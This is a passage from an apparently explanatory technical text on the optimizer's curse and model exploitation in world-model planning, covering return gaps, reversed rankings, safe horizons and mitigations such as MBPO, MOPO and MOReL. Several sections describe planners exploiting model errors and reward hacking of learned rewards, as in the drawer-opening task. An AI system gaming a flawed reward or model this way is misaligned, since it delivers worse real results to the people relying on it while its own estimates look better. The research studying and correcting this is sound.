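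Sometimes the estimates themselves provide a prior. A reader's comment on the blog post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* describes a game with ten boxes of coins. One box has a reliable label of 50. The other nine are labelled 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, so the box labelled 60 looks best, but each of these nine labels includes random noise equal to the difference between the rolls of two 20-sided dice.

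The nine noisy labels have a mean of 48.6 and a variance of 71.5. The dice alone produce a variance of 66.5, which leaves about 5 for real differences between the boxes. So α is 5/71.5 = 0.07, and the corrected forecast for the box labelled 60 is 49.4, slightly below the reliable 50. All nine boxes actually held 45 coins, so the correction leads to the right choice, although nine labels give only a rough estimate of the prior.

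This is a simple version of hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which the 2006 paper also used. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) describes a second paper that took the same approach a year later and received almost no attention.

In a simulator, a tester can estimate α directly by executing a random sample of candidate plans and fitting a straight line that predicts real return from imagined return. Its slope is α. The sample should come from the same search as the plans to be corrected, and the line may not hold for the winning plan if its imagined return is far above the rest.

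### Re-scoring with a second model

A tester can also search with one model and score the winning plan with another. If the second model's errors are unbiased and independent of the first's, the search doesn't favour plans that the second model overrates. In the 300-plan example, the first model predicts 4.1 for the winner and the second predicts 2.0 on average. A single score from the second model is still noisy, so the tester should average over many starting states. The second model must also play no part in choosing the plan. If the tester re-scores the ten best plans with the second model and picks a new winner by those scores, the winner's score will again tend to be too high, though by less.

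Scoring the winning plan with a second model does not remove the errors that both models share. If the two models' errors have correlation r and the same spread, the second model overstates the winner's value by r times as much as the first. Lu and colleagues measured the independent share of the error between pairs of checkpoints as one minus the correlation between their errors on the best tenth of the candidates. This share ranged from 0% to 28% for checkpoints trained the same way with different random seeds, and from 13% to 32% for checkpoints trained with different recipes.

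At an independent share of 10%, the second model in the example would still predict 3.9. Even at 32%, it would predict 3.4, far above the 2.0 that the plan delivers. These checkpoints all continued from the same released models, so models trained completely separately might share less error.

Lu and colleagues also used their checkpoints to choose plans. Averaging the scores of M models divides the standard deviation of the independent errors by √M but leaves the shared errors unchanged. On PushT, a planner that combined three LeWorldModel checkpoints and penalized disagreement among them succeeded 92.0% of the time, compared with 89.6% for a single checkpoint and 89.3% for a single checkpoint with three times as many samples. Over nine planned comparisons, the average gain was only 0.5 points. Combining scores improved candidate selection most where the checkpoints shared the least error.

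More data doesn't necessarily make two models' errors independent. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives a simple example in which a robot pushes a block with a strength between 0 and 1. The reward rises steadily to 10 at a strength of 0.99, then drops to 0 at full strength because the block falls off the table. A model that can only fit a straight line through zero learns a slope of 9.95 from unlimited data. Its average squared error is only 0.33, but the action it rates highest is full strength, where the predicted reward is 9.95 and the real reward is 0. A second model of the same type, trained on new data, learns the same line, so checking the prediction against it wouldn't reveal the error.

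### The winner's curse in data-driven decisions

Bastani and colleagues call the same problem in business and public policy the "winner's curse". They examined 55 *Management Science* papers that fitted a model to data, optimized decisions with it and reported an improvement. In 53 of them, the evidence for the improvement came from a model, and 35 used the same model for optimization and evaluation. Twenty-five papers defended their results by citing the model's predictive accuracy.

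To test this practice, the researchers simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 locations in the United States. A simulated person's chance of finding work depended on the person and the location, but no combination was especially good. Since every location had a fixed number of places, no assignment could raise expected employment. The researchers trained three types of model on 33,000 simulated refugees and used them to assign 1,000 others. All three predicted improvements. The algorithm from an influential earlier study, which used boosted decision trees, predicted a gain of about 60%, although the true gain was zero. Published estimates for real refugee programmes range from 22% to 75%.

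Re-scoring did not reliably solve the problem. The researchers resampled the training data 250 times and evaluated the assignments with models trained on the new samples. Most of the false gain disappeared for one type of model. It shrank but stayed large for the boosted trees, and it was at least as large as before for a regularized regression. The resampled data overlapped with the original data, so the new models were not independent of the original ones.

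The simulation shows that this kind of evaluation can produce a large estimated gain when there is no real gain, but it doesn't prove that the real programmes failed. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the earlier research teams produced new estimates that don't depend on a model's predictions.

Such estimates can use inverse probability weighting. If the original assignments were random with known probabilities, the evaluator keeps only the people whose actual location matches the new assignment, and gives more weight to those whose match was less likely. The result is unbiased if the evaluator uses data that wasn't used to choose the assignment. But it is very noisy with 43 locations, and the method is unworkable for most long plans. If each recorded action were chosen at random from four options, only about one recording in a billion would match a given 15-step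 plan. For a world model, the practical alternative is to execute the chosen plan.

The curse can also affect real trials. If five policies each succeed half the time and a tester runs each one ten times, the highest observed success rate will average 68%. Retesting the winner in new trials gives an unbiased estimate of its success rate.

### Correcting the forecast or changing the choice

Splitting the data between optimization and evaluation removes the bias from reusing the same data, but leaves less data for finding a good decision. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, derive a formula for the bias and subtract it. They tested it on a portfolio problem with 40 dimensions and 100 data points, where they had to choose how cautious to make the optimizer. The uncorrected estimate was too optimistic, and the estimate from splitting the data five ways was too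 pessimistic because each decision used less data. The formula was accurate enough to identify the best level of caution. The formula requires knowing mathematically how the decision depends on the data, which is hard to work out for a CEM search through a large neural network.

A corrected forecast can show that a policy is poor, but it doesn't find a better one. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) changes how the policy is chosen, considering both its expected improvement and its expected z-score, which is the improvement divided by its standard error in a later test on separate data. The policy with the highest expected z-score stays close to the one that collected the data, and departs from it most where the predicted benefit is large and outcomes vary little. Policies with a larger expected improvement than this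 one are harder to confirm as improvements, so the user has to decide how much certainty to give up.

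## When optimization finds the model's mistakes

Random errors are enough to produce the optimizer's curse, but a stronger search can still find better plans. In the 300-plan example, adding candidates widened the return gap but also raised the chosen plan's real return. It is worse when the model is consistently wrong in the same way in the same place, like the straight-line model, under which pushing the block off the table always looks best. A stronger search then moves towards plans where the model makes this error, and the real return can fall while the imagined return keeps rising.

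This is model exploitation. Testing the policy from new starting states in the same model is not enough to expose it, because the model tends to make consistent mistakes, as *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* points out.

### Reversed preferences

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, a theoretical paper from May 2026, defines exploitation as a disagreement about which of two policies is better. A model is exploitable, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

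J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

Whether a model is exploitable depends only on the order in which it ranks the routes, not on the size of its errors. In the three-route example, the model that predicted 8, 6 and 10 is exploitable because it ranks the third route above the first. The model that predicted 12, 10 and 9 is not exploitable, although its return gap was 4. The model that predicted 4, 6 and 5 had a return gap of zero but is exploitable because it ranks the second route above the first.

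A model can also get the order wrong without reversing any pair. If it predicted 8, 5 and 5, it would miss the difference between the second and third routes but never prefer the worse one. The paper's main theorem gives two conditions that rule out this harmless kind of error. First, the policy set must contain an open subset, meaning some policy that gives every action a positive probability, together with all policies close enough to it. Second, neither the real nor the imagined returns can be the same for every policy (the paper calls such returns trivial). Under these conditions, the real and imagined returns either order all the policies identically, which the paper calls being equivalent, or reverse at least one pair.

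The proof compares gradients, the directions in which small changes to the policy raise each return fastest. Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities. The real return rises by 2 per unit of the first and 1 per unit of the second, while the imagined return rises by 1 and 2. Raising the first probability by 0.01 and lowering the second by 0.01 changes the real return by +0.01 and the imagined return by −0.01, so the old and new policies are a reversed pair. Such a step exists wherever the two gradients point in different directions, so avoiding reversed pairs requires the gradients to point the same way throughout the open subset. Because returns are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities, agreement in a small region extends to all policies, and the imagined return must then rank every pair of policies in the same order as the real return.

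The theorem also holds for the set of nearly deterministic policies and for the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best, so restricting the optimizer to good policies doesn't remove the reversals.

But the theorem proves only that reversals exist. They may be tiny, and the optimizer may never reach them. In the example with two probabilities, the model is exploitable but still useful. An optimizer that followed the imagined gradient would raise the first probability by 0.01 and the second by 0.02, which would raise the real return by 0.04.

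The theorem also assumes a finite number of states and actions. A policy network with a thousand weights can't adjust its action probabilities independently in a million states, so its policies don't contain an open subset. But the gradient argument still applies to the network's weights, so reversals are likely for these policies too.

### The link to reward hacking

A wrong reward function can cause the same trouble as a wrong transition rule. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a substitute reward unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the true one, and proves that useful unhackable rewards almost never exist on large policy sets. The proof relies on returns being linear in the rewards. They are not linear in the transition probabilities, because changing one transition affects how often the agent reaches every later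 state. The 2026 paper therefore uses the gradient argument, which yields the result for rewards as a special case.

Every case of exploitation corresponds to a case of reward hacking. Suppose π is really better but the model ranks π′ higher. We can define a new reward for each state-action pair, equal to how often π′ visits it in the real environment minus how often π does, with later visits discounted as usual. Under this reward π′ beats π, so a designer with a perfect model and this wrong reward would make the same mistake of choosing π′.

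The converse is false. Suppose the true reward is 1 for every left turn, one policy always turns left, and another always turns right. A reward model that wrongly rewards right turns instead reverses the ranking of the two policies, but no error in the transition model can do so, because the policies' returns don't depend on where the agent ends up.

The two problems also differ on finite policy sets. Under mild conditions, every finite set has an unhackable reward that is not equivalent to the true one, but the paper finds no such guarantee for transition models. This does not imply that a model will misrank the policies. In the paper's counterexample, every transition model orders the three policies correctly, because one always earns the reward, another never does and the third sometimes does. A company choosing among eight finished policies may well have a model that reverses no pair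 of them.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more practically, as the optimized policy earning less true reward than a base policy. For a world model, the equivalent is a negative policy lift.

### A safe horizon

To separate serious reversals from negligible ones, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also defines ε-exploitation, in which both differences must exceed a tolerance ε:

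J(π) − J(π′) > ε and Ĵ(π′) − Ĵ(π) > ε.

Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

[J(π) − Ĵ(π)] + [Ĵ(π′) − J(π′)] > 2ε.

Each bracket compares the two returns of a single policy, so the tight simulation lemma limits it to some B. A reversal larger than ε is therefore impossible if B is at most ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, the same in the model and in reality, and a largest total variation error of δ, this is the case as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is no longer than

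H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

For δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the square root is √400 = 20, so H = (2 + 20)/2 = 11, which corresponds to γ ≈ 0.909. The paper also gives a simpler, slightly more conservative rule, √(ε/δ), which allows a horizon of 10.

A variant of the earlier machine example reaches this limit. A working machine earns 1 per step and can run in two modes. Mode A is harmless and mode B breaks the machine with probability 0.01 per step, but the model swaps the two. At an effective horizon of 11, A really earns 11 and B earns 10, while the model predicts 10 for A and 11 for B. At γ = 0.99, the real returns are 100 and 50.25, and the model swaps them too. Keeping the tolerance at 1 over this longer horizon would require cutting the model's error from 0.01 to about 0.0001, so the model must be almost a hundred times as accurate for a horizon about nine times as long.

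The tolerance does not limit regret. Suppose mode B really breaks the machine with probability 0.02, and the model predicts 0.01 for both modes. The error δ is still 0.01. At a horizon of 11, mode B really earns 9.2 and the other mode earns 11, but the model predicts 10 for both. A planner that chooses mode B therefore loses 1.8, even though the model has not ranked the modes in the wrong order. The general limit on regret, 2B, is 2 here.

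### Planning less far with a poorer model

The advice to shorten the horizon when the model is poor is older. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) used one discount for planning and another for judging the resulting policy. They generated 1,000 random decision problems with ten states and two actions, and estimated a model of each from 5 to 50 recorded runs of ten random steps. They judged every policy at γ = 0.99, but the planning discount that gave the best policies averaged less than 0.65 at every amount of data. This shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to under three. The best planning discount rose as the data increased.

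Their explanation is overfitting. At a planning discount of 0, only the immediate reward matters, so if each state has a single action with the highest immediate reward, only one policy can be optimal, whatever the transitions are. As the discount approaches 1, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible deterministic policies could each be optimal under some transition rule. A planner with a long horizon therefore chooses from many more policies, and errors in the estimated model can make more of them look good.

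Jiang and colleagues also prove a bound on the resulting loss. For rewards of at most 1, the first part is

1/(1 − γ_eval) − 1/(1 − γ),

the difference between the effective horizon that counts and the one used for planning. It shrinks as the planning discount γ rises. The second part reflects the errors in the estimated model and grows with γ, so some intermediate value is best. The bound is too loose to choose γ by, since the first part alone is 90 out of a possible 100 when γ is 0.9 and γ_eval is 0.99. Cross-validation worked better. They planned in a model estimated from two thirds of the data, evaluated the policy in a model estimated from the rest, and repeated this for each third. The discounts chosen this way did nearly as well as the best fixed discount at every amount of data.

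The errors in this study came from small random samples, so they resemble the optimizer's curse more than a consistent mistake, and more data removes them. The safe horizon covers both kinds of error but assumes that planning and evaluation use the same discount. If the task itself has γ = 0.99, planning at 0.909 ignores later rewards that count, and the first part of the 2015 bound limits the resulting loss.

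### Increasing the optimization strength

Neither theory shows whether a particular optimizer will find a particular model's mistakes. A tester can find out by making the optimizer stronger and tracking both imagined and real return.

1. Choose one setting that controls the strength, such as the number of CEM rounds, samples, gradient steps or policy updates, and keep the others fixed.
2. At several levels, take the plan or policy that the optimizer would return, record its imagined return, and execute it from the same starting states. One search can supply all the levels if the tester saves the plan after every round.
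3. Repeat the test with the true simulator in place of the model. If the real return still falls, the planner or its objective is at fault.
4. Plot both returns against the strength, and find the point where the real return stops rising.
5. Check that point on new starting states, because the best of many levels partly reflects luck.

For example, suppose we add a fourth route to the original three, whose real and imagined returns are both 0. Suppose also that the optimizer picks each route with a probability proportional to exp(ηĴ), where η is the optimization strength. At η = 0 it picks at random, and at a very large η it always picks the route with the highest imagined return.

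| Strength η | Average imagined return | Average real return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | 7.2 | 5.5 |
| 0.3 | 8.5 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 9.7 | 5.4 |
| Very large | 10.0 | 5.0 |

At first, strengthening the search mostly shifts probability away from the worthless route, which raises the real return too. After η = 0.3, it mostly shifts probability from the first two routes to the overrated third one. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) proves that, for any optimizer of this kind, the average real return rises with search strength exactly when real and imagined returns are positively correlated under the optimizer's current probabilities.

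A widening gap between imagined and real return is weak evidence of exploitation by itself, because the optimizer's curse also widens the gap. A falling real return is much stronger evidence, because it means the optimizer has replaced a better plan with a worse one that the model scores higher.

### The search that forgot its solutions

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran this test on released world models. They executed CEM's plan after every round, without replanning. With DINO-WM on 148 problems from the two-room Wall task, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout. On all 61 problems where they could compare a failed final plan with an earlier successful one, the failed plan had the lower predicted cost.

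The researchers traced the failures to a consistent error in the training data. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the images, but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, so it predicted half the true change in position, even though its validation loss was normal. CEM exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, success after 30 rounds rose to 82%. In a smaller test on 50 problems, success was 84% after fine-tuning on the corrected positions but only 42% after fine-tuning on the original ones, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement.

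The number of rounds mattered more than the number of samples. Tripling the samples per round changed success after 30 rounds from 39% to 45%, which was not a significant gain. Doubling the rounds lowered success to 28%, a drop that a test varying only the number of samples would not have shown.

Tian and colleagues summarize each test by its adversarial rate, which is the share of problems that the final plan fails, out of those solved after at least one round. For DINO-WM on Wall with CEM, the rate was 52% (64 of 122). Across thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, it was between 14% and 68% for seven and at most 8% for the other six.

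This rate can exaggerate the harm, because it ignores problems that later rounds solve for the first time. With LeWorldModel on Cube, the rate was 16%, but overall success fell only from a peak of 68% to 64%. On TwoRoom, success fell from 80% to 77%, which may be due to chance. When the researchers chose the stopping round on separate problems, stopping early on TwoRoom gave the same 77% as the full search, though it still gave 56% on Wall and 68% on Cube. The whole curve is therefore worth reporting along with the rate.

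The result also depends on the model. In Zhang and Li's test, a larger search greatly improved JEPA-WM's single plans on Wall. Tian and colleagues found an adversarial rate of only 14% for the same model with CEM.

### Searching against a learned reward

Bakshi and Bose tested planners that use rewards learned from comparisons of recorded behaviour. In most experiments, the planner used the true simulator, so the learned reward was the only part of the model that could be wrong. The planner, MPPI, sampled variations on the actions of a policy trained by imitation. A temperature setting controlled the strength of the search. The table gives average true returns.

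| Task and labels | Imitation policy alone | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half cheetah, crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

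The last column is the control, which uses the true reward. There, hard search beat the imitation policy on every task except hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. On hopper, the planner looked only 20 steps ahead and missed later falls, so the learned reward is not the only cause of poor results on that task. Hard search can also help when it uses the learned reward. On a window-opening task, it raised the return from 295 without search to between 375 and 392.

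With a reward learned from human labels, gentle search opened the drawer in all 20 runs and hard search opened it in none. In recorded episodes, the arm pulled about 10 cm short of the handle. The learned reward had agreed with 97% of held-out human comparisons, the highest accuracy in the study. With a reward learned from 500 synthetic labels for the same task, held-out accuracy was 88%, but the correlation between learned and true returns among the planner's own candidates was only 0.07. Bakshi and Bose therefore recommend checking a learned reward on the plans the planner proposes. Disagreement among several learned rewards is a poor substitute because rewards trained on the same labels share mistakes, and in this study it understated the error by a factor of up to 2.8.

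They also tried to tell overrated states from chance by applying the learned reward, after each run, to the episode the robot had actually executed. For the drawer with synthetic labels, harder search raised this score sharply while the true return fell, so the robot had reached states that the learned reward overrates. For the plate, and for the drawer with human labels, the score fell too. Bakshi and Bose interpret this drop as the optimizer's curse. The human-label case fits less well, because the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs, which used five separately trained rewards. This suggests a mistake that all five shared.

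To check the result on half cheetah and the drawer, the planner also used learned dynamics. Hard search with the true reward still beat the imitation policy, while harder search with the learned reward still lowered the return, so the learned dynamics alone did not cause the failures.

### When the returns stay together

The optimizer and the task both affect whether imagined and real returns diverge. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, plotted imagined and real rewards during a single search. The two stayed close on cartpole but diverged on half cheetah, much more with gradient-based Adam than with CEM. They argue that a more efficient optimizer is more likely to exploit the model. But Younger found a similar return gap for gradient-based and sampling planners, so following gradients doesn't always make exploitation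 worse.

Policies trained in a model also differ in how well their imagined returns predict their real returns. *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tracked both returns for nine training configurations on a simulated inverted pendulum. Some policies scored highly in the model but close to zero in the environment. By contrast, *When to Trust Your Model* trained a hopper policy on short imagined rollouts and found that its returns in the model and in the environment were highly correlated. The paper suggests that short rollouts give the policy less opportunity to rely on the model's errors. Spieler and Behnke gave a similar explanation for their small gaps on Acrobot.

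Small tests can't settle whether extra optimization exploits a model's errors. Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts*, gave a learned planner 4, 8 or 12 updates at a single decision on PushT and 8 at every later decision. The planner succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 of 16 cases. In both cases that changed from success to failure, the extra updates had lowered the predicted cost, as exploitation would. But both came from the same starting scene, one of only eight, so they amount to little more than one observation.

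## Ways to reduce the gap and how they change the measurements

If an optimizer exploits a model's mistakes, a developer can keep the optimizer away from them or correct them. Either approach can raise the real return. But some methods also change what the imagined return measures, so the reported gap can shrink while the model and the chosen plan stay the same.

### Short rollouts from real states

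*When to Trust Your Model* introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which gives errors little time to build up by imagining short rollouts instead of whole episodes. Each rollout starts from a randomly chosen recorded state and follows the current policy for k steps in the model. MBPO trains the policy on many of these rollouts, keeps collecting real data with it, and regularly retrains the model.

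The paper's bound for this scheme compares the policy's real return J with J_k, the return of a mixed rollout. The mixed rollout follows the data-collecting policy in the real environment up to a random point, then the new policy in the model for k steps. For rewards of at most 1, the bound simplifies to

J ≥ J_k − 2[γᵏε_π/(1 − γ)² + kε_m/(1 − γ)].

As before, ε_π measures how far the new policy's actions differ from the old one's, but ε_m is now the model's average error on the states that the new policy visits. Longer rollouts reduce the ε_π term but increase the ε_m term. With γ = 0.9, ε_π = 0.05 and ε_m = 0.02, the amount subtracted is 10 at k = 0, 7.5 at k = 9 and 12.4 at k = 30. The largest possible return is 10, so the guarantee is weak, but it is stronger with short rollouts than with none. Comparing k = 0 with k = 1 shows that using the model can improve the guarantee exactly when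 ε_m is smaller than ε_π.

Results on hopper were similar. The best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training, but using single-step rollouts throughout kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and those of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. The underlying model-free algorithm learned only slightly faster when given as many policy updates as MBPO, so the extra updates don't explain the gain. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to reach the performance the model-free algorithm reached in 3 million.

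MBPO's imagined returns tended to be lower than its real returns, so its gap was usually negative. Because the gap depends on the horizon, a tester should measure it over a full episode in the model, even if the training rollouts were short. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) builds on MBPO by estimating where the model is reliable and adjusting the rollouts to match.

### Ensembles

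An ensemble is a set of models trained on the same task with different random starting weights or resampled data. Its members usually agree except where data are scarce. PETS, a planner that Kurtland Chua and others introduced in 2018, uses an ensemble to search for actions directly. MBPO instead trains a policy on an ensemble's predictions, picking a member at random for each one. The policy therefore gains less from a mistake that only one member makes, but it can still exploit mistakes that all members share.

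An algorithm can also use disagreement between ensemble members as a warning sign and lower the score of any plan that passes through states where it occurs.

### Penalties for uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from every predicted reward. If u is the estimated uncertainty at a state and action, the new reward is r̂ − λu, where λ sets the degree of caution. A whole plan or policy then has the score

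Ĵ − λU,

where U is the discounted sum of the uncertainties along the imagined path. Unlike uniform shrinkage, this penalty can change which plan wins.

They prove that the score is never higher than the real return if λu is large enough at every state and action. Like the identity behind the simulation lemma, their proof splits the return gap into one contribution per step. If λu is at least as large as each contribution, subtracting it removes at least as much as the model's errors could have added. The policy π̂ with the highest score then satisfies

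J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λU(π)

for every other policy π. The penalty appears twice because the score subtracts λU(π) and the model may also underrate π by that much. The result is therefore nearly as good as any policy that stays where uncertainty is low, but the guarantee is weak compared with a good policy that goes elsewhere.

In practice, MOPO takes u to be the largest standard deviation that any ensemble member predicts. This value is not guaranteed to be at least as large as the true error, so users choose λ by hand.

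Yu, Thomas and colleagues tested the penalty on D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data from simulated robots, where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100. MOPO scored higher than MBPO without a penalty on 11 of 12 datasets, although the results overlapped on several. MOPO also worked on tasks unlike those in the data, so a penalty doesn't have to confine the agent to what the data contain. From recordings of a half cheetah running, it learned to jump while running, with a return of 4,017, compared with 2,971 without a penalty and 1,809 for the best recorded episode.

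The exception among the 12 was hopper with a mixture of expert and mediocre data, where MOPO scored 23.7, MBPO 56.0, and simple imitation of the data 111.9. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) still reports that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance when the data contain it. The formula remains standard, though, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents r − λu as the generic penalty for learning from fixed data with a model.

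A stricter method did much better on the same hopper data. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) trains four models and treats a state-action pair as unknown if any two of their predictions differ by more than a threshold. An imagined episode that enters an unknown region moves to a "halt" state, where it collects a low reward forever. This method scored 108.7, so caution in itself doesn't prevent expert performance.

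Without this safeguard, the real return on several tasks fell after a few hundred policy updates. With it, learning was stable and the real return almost always rose. The imagined return in the pessimistic model tracked the real return closely and never substantially exceeded it.

### How a penalty changes the reported gap

In the three-route example, the first route's real and imagined returns are both 8, while the third has a real return of 5 and an imagined return of 10. Suppose the planner compares only these two routes, and an ensemble gives the first an uncertainty U of 0.5 and the third a U of 3.

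| λ | Score, first route | Score, third route | Choice | Real return | Gap using the score | Gap without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 10 | Third | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 7.75 | 8.5 | Third | 5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 7 | First | 8 | −0.5 | 0 |

The choice changes at λ = 0.8, where both routes score 7.6. Above that, the penalty does its job and the robot earns 3 more. At λ = 0.5, the robot still takes the worse route and the model still overrates it by 5, but the reported gap has fallen to 3.5. For any given plan,

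gap using the score = gap without the penalty − λU,

so a developer can make the reported gap smaller just by raising λ.

The gap measured without the penalty also falls to zero at λ = 1, because the planner now chooses a route that the model predicts correctly. The complete system has improved, but the model would still overrate the third route without the penalty.

Kidambi and colleagues found a close match between imagined and real return, which is good evidence that their pessimistic return is a safe forecast. The match doesn't show how accurate the underlying model was, because the halt rule lowered the imagined return of any policy that entered an unknown region.

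### The cost of caution

Suppose instead that the third route really earns 10, as the model predicts, but the ensemble is just as uncertain about it. At λ = 1 the robot still takes the first route and earns 2 less than it could have. Neither version of the gap shows this loss.

Kidambi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can class a region as unknown even when the model predicts it well. Their theory limits how far the pessimistic return can exceed the real one, but the pessimistic return can still be much too low. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, returns lie between −100 and 100. If a policy first enters an unknown region at step 50, its pessimistic return can be up to 121 too low, even if the model is perfect everywhere else. If it first enters one at step 300, the return can be up to 9.8 too low. Good plans that enter unknown regions early are therefore the most likely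 to be rejected.

Some of the loss comes from limits in the data rather than from caution, and reducing it requires better data. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that no method restricted to a fixed dataset can always find a near-optimal policy if the best behaviour lies outside the data. On hopper, their method achieved a return of 3,642 with data from a partly trained policy but only 2,354 with the same amount of random data.

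### Collecting data where the planner goes

The most direct way to reduce the gap is to execute the optimized plan, add the result to the training data and retrain the model. In the three-route example, one trip along the third route would show that it earns 5. A model that learned this would rank the first route highest, so the real return would rise to 8 and the gap would close.

This corrects overrated plans much better than underrated ones. In the earlier variant where the model predicts 4, 6 and 5, it underrates the first route, so the robot takes the second and the new data only match the prediction. The gap stays at zero and the regret at 2. Some exploration is therefore necessary, for example with random actions or plans that the model rates slightly lower.

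After retraining, the tester has to measure the gap again on fresh runs.

### Training against the policy that exposes the model most

Dann and colleagues, most of them at Google Research, make the search for errors part of the training. Their objective is

min over models, max over policies, of |J(π) − Ĵ(π)|.

An adversary searches for the policy with the largest absolute difference between real and imagined return, and training adjusts the model to reduce that difference. Because the difference is absolute, underrated policies count as well as overrated ones. In the 4, 6 and 5 example, the adversary would choose the first route, which a reward-seeking planner never tries.

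Searching over all policies this way is hard, so they replace it with an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The agent acts in the real environment, but its reward at each step is the model's prediction error there, measured by Wasserstein distance. If E is the highest discounted total error that any policy can collect, and the imagined value changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

largest |J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ γLE.

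This bound accounts for how often a policy can reach the errors. In the earlier block example, an error of 0.1 cm at every step limited the gap to 0.45. If a policy could reach that error only once, at the first step, E would be 0.1 and the limit would be 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045.

The practical algorithm trains three networks: a critic that estimates where the model's predictions differ from real outcomes, a policy that collects data in those places, and the model itself, which learns from that data. In a simple demonstration, an agent had to pass through an opening in a wall against a strong wind. Random data barely covered the opening, but the algorithm soon concentrated its sampling there.

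In accuracy tests on five control tasks, the method cut the error in sensitive regions, such as contacts and joint limits, by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. On the pendulum, the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076 while the error in the sensitive regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, so comparing averages would have favoured the wrong model. But the baseline had only the initial data, which deliberately under-represented these regions, so the gains come at least partly from new data, not just from a better objective.

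A second experiment was fairer because each method got a million real steps. The baseline collected its data with a reward-seeking policy and trained its model for likelihood. The researchers then trained a new policy entirely inside each finished model, without any penalty for uncertainty, and ran it in the real environment (here the trusted simulator). Policies trained in the adversarial method's models came close to the best possible return on all four tasks, while those trained in the baseline's models failed on three. This is strong evidence for the method as a whole, but it doesn't separate the effects of data collection and training loss, since the two methods differed in both. The results include only real returns, so they don't show how accurately each model predicted those returns.

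Deliberately seeking badly modelled states may be unsafe on a physical robot. A million steps is also far more than many robots can supply.

### Repairing transitions from preferences

When new data are too expensive or dangerous to collect, people may still be able to recognize impossible predictions. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) propose showing a person two imagined transitions and asking which is more realistic. Asking which is more successful would reinforce errors such as walking through a maze wall, which gets the imagined agent to the goal sooner.

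RENEW asks people which of two outcomes is more realistic and trains the dynamics model directly on their answers. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to the agent passing through a wall and 0.2 to it staying put. The predicted chance that a person will judge staying put more realistic is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 25%. If the person chooses it, training raises its probability relative to passing through the wall. RENEW asks most of its questions about states where an ensemble's predictions disagree.

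The researchers gave pretrained maze models 1,600 such labels. The table shows the percentage of transitions that each model predicted correctly.

| Maze | Before | Questions spread evenly | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, RENEW improved the model, while spreading the questions evenly made it worse. However, preferences carry little information. A model trained from scratch on preference labels needed about a million of them to match one trained on 1,000 recorded transitions.

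The labels came from a program that knew the true transitions, whereas human labelers would make mistakes and might miss subtle errors. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction error and uncertainty, so the effect on real return and on the gap is still unknown. Choosing questions by ensemble disagreement also tends to miss errors that all the models share.

### Training the model and policy together

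Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, train the model and the policy with one shared objective. The objective adds a term to the logarithm of each reward, and this term is negative when a predicted transition is less likely in reality than in the model. A classifier trained to tell real transitions from imagined ones estimates the term. If the classifier is perfect, the objective never exceeds the logarithm of the real expected return, for any model and policy.

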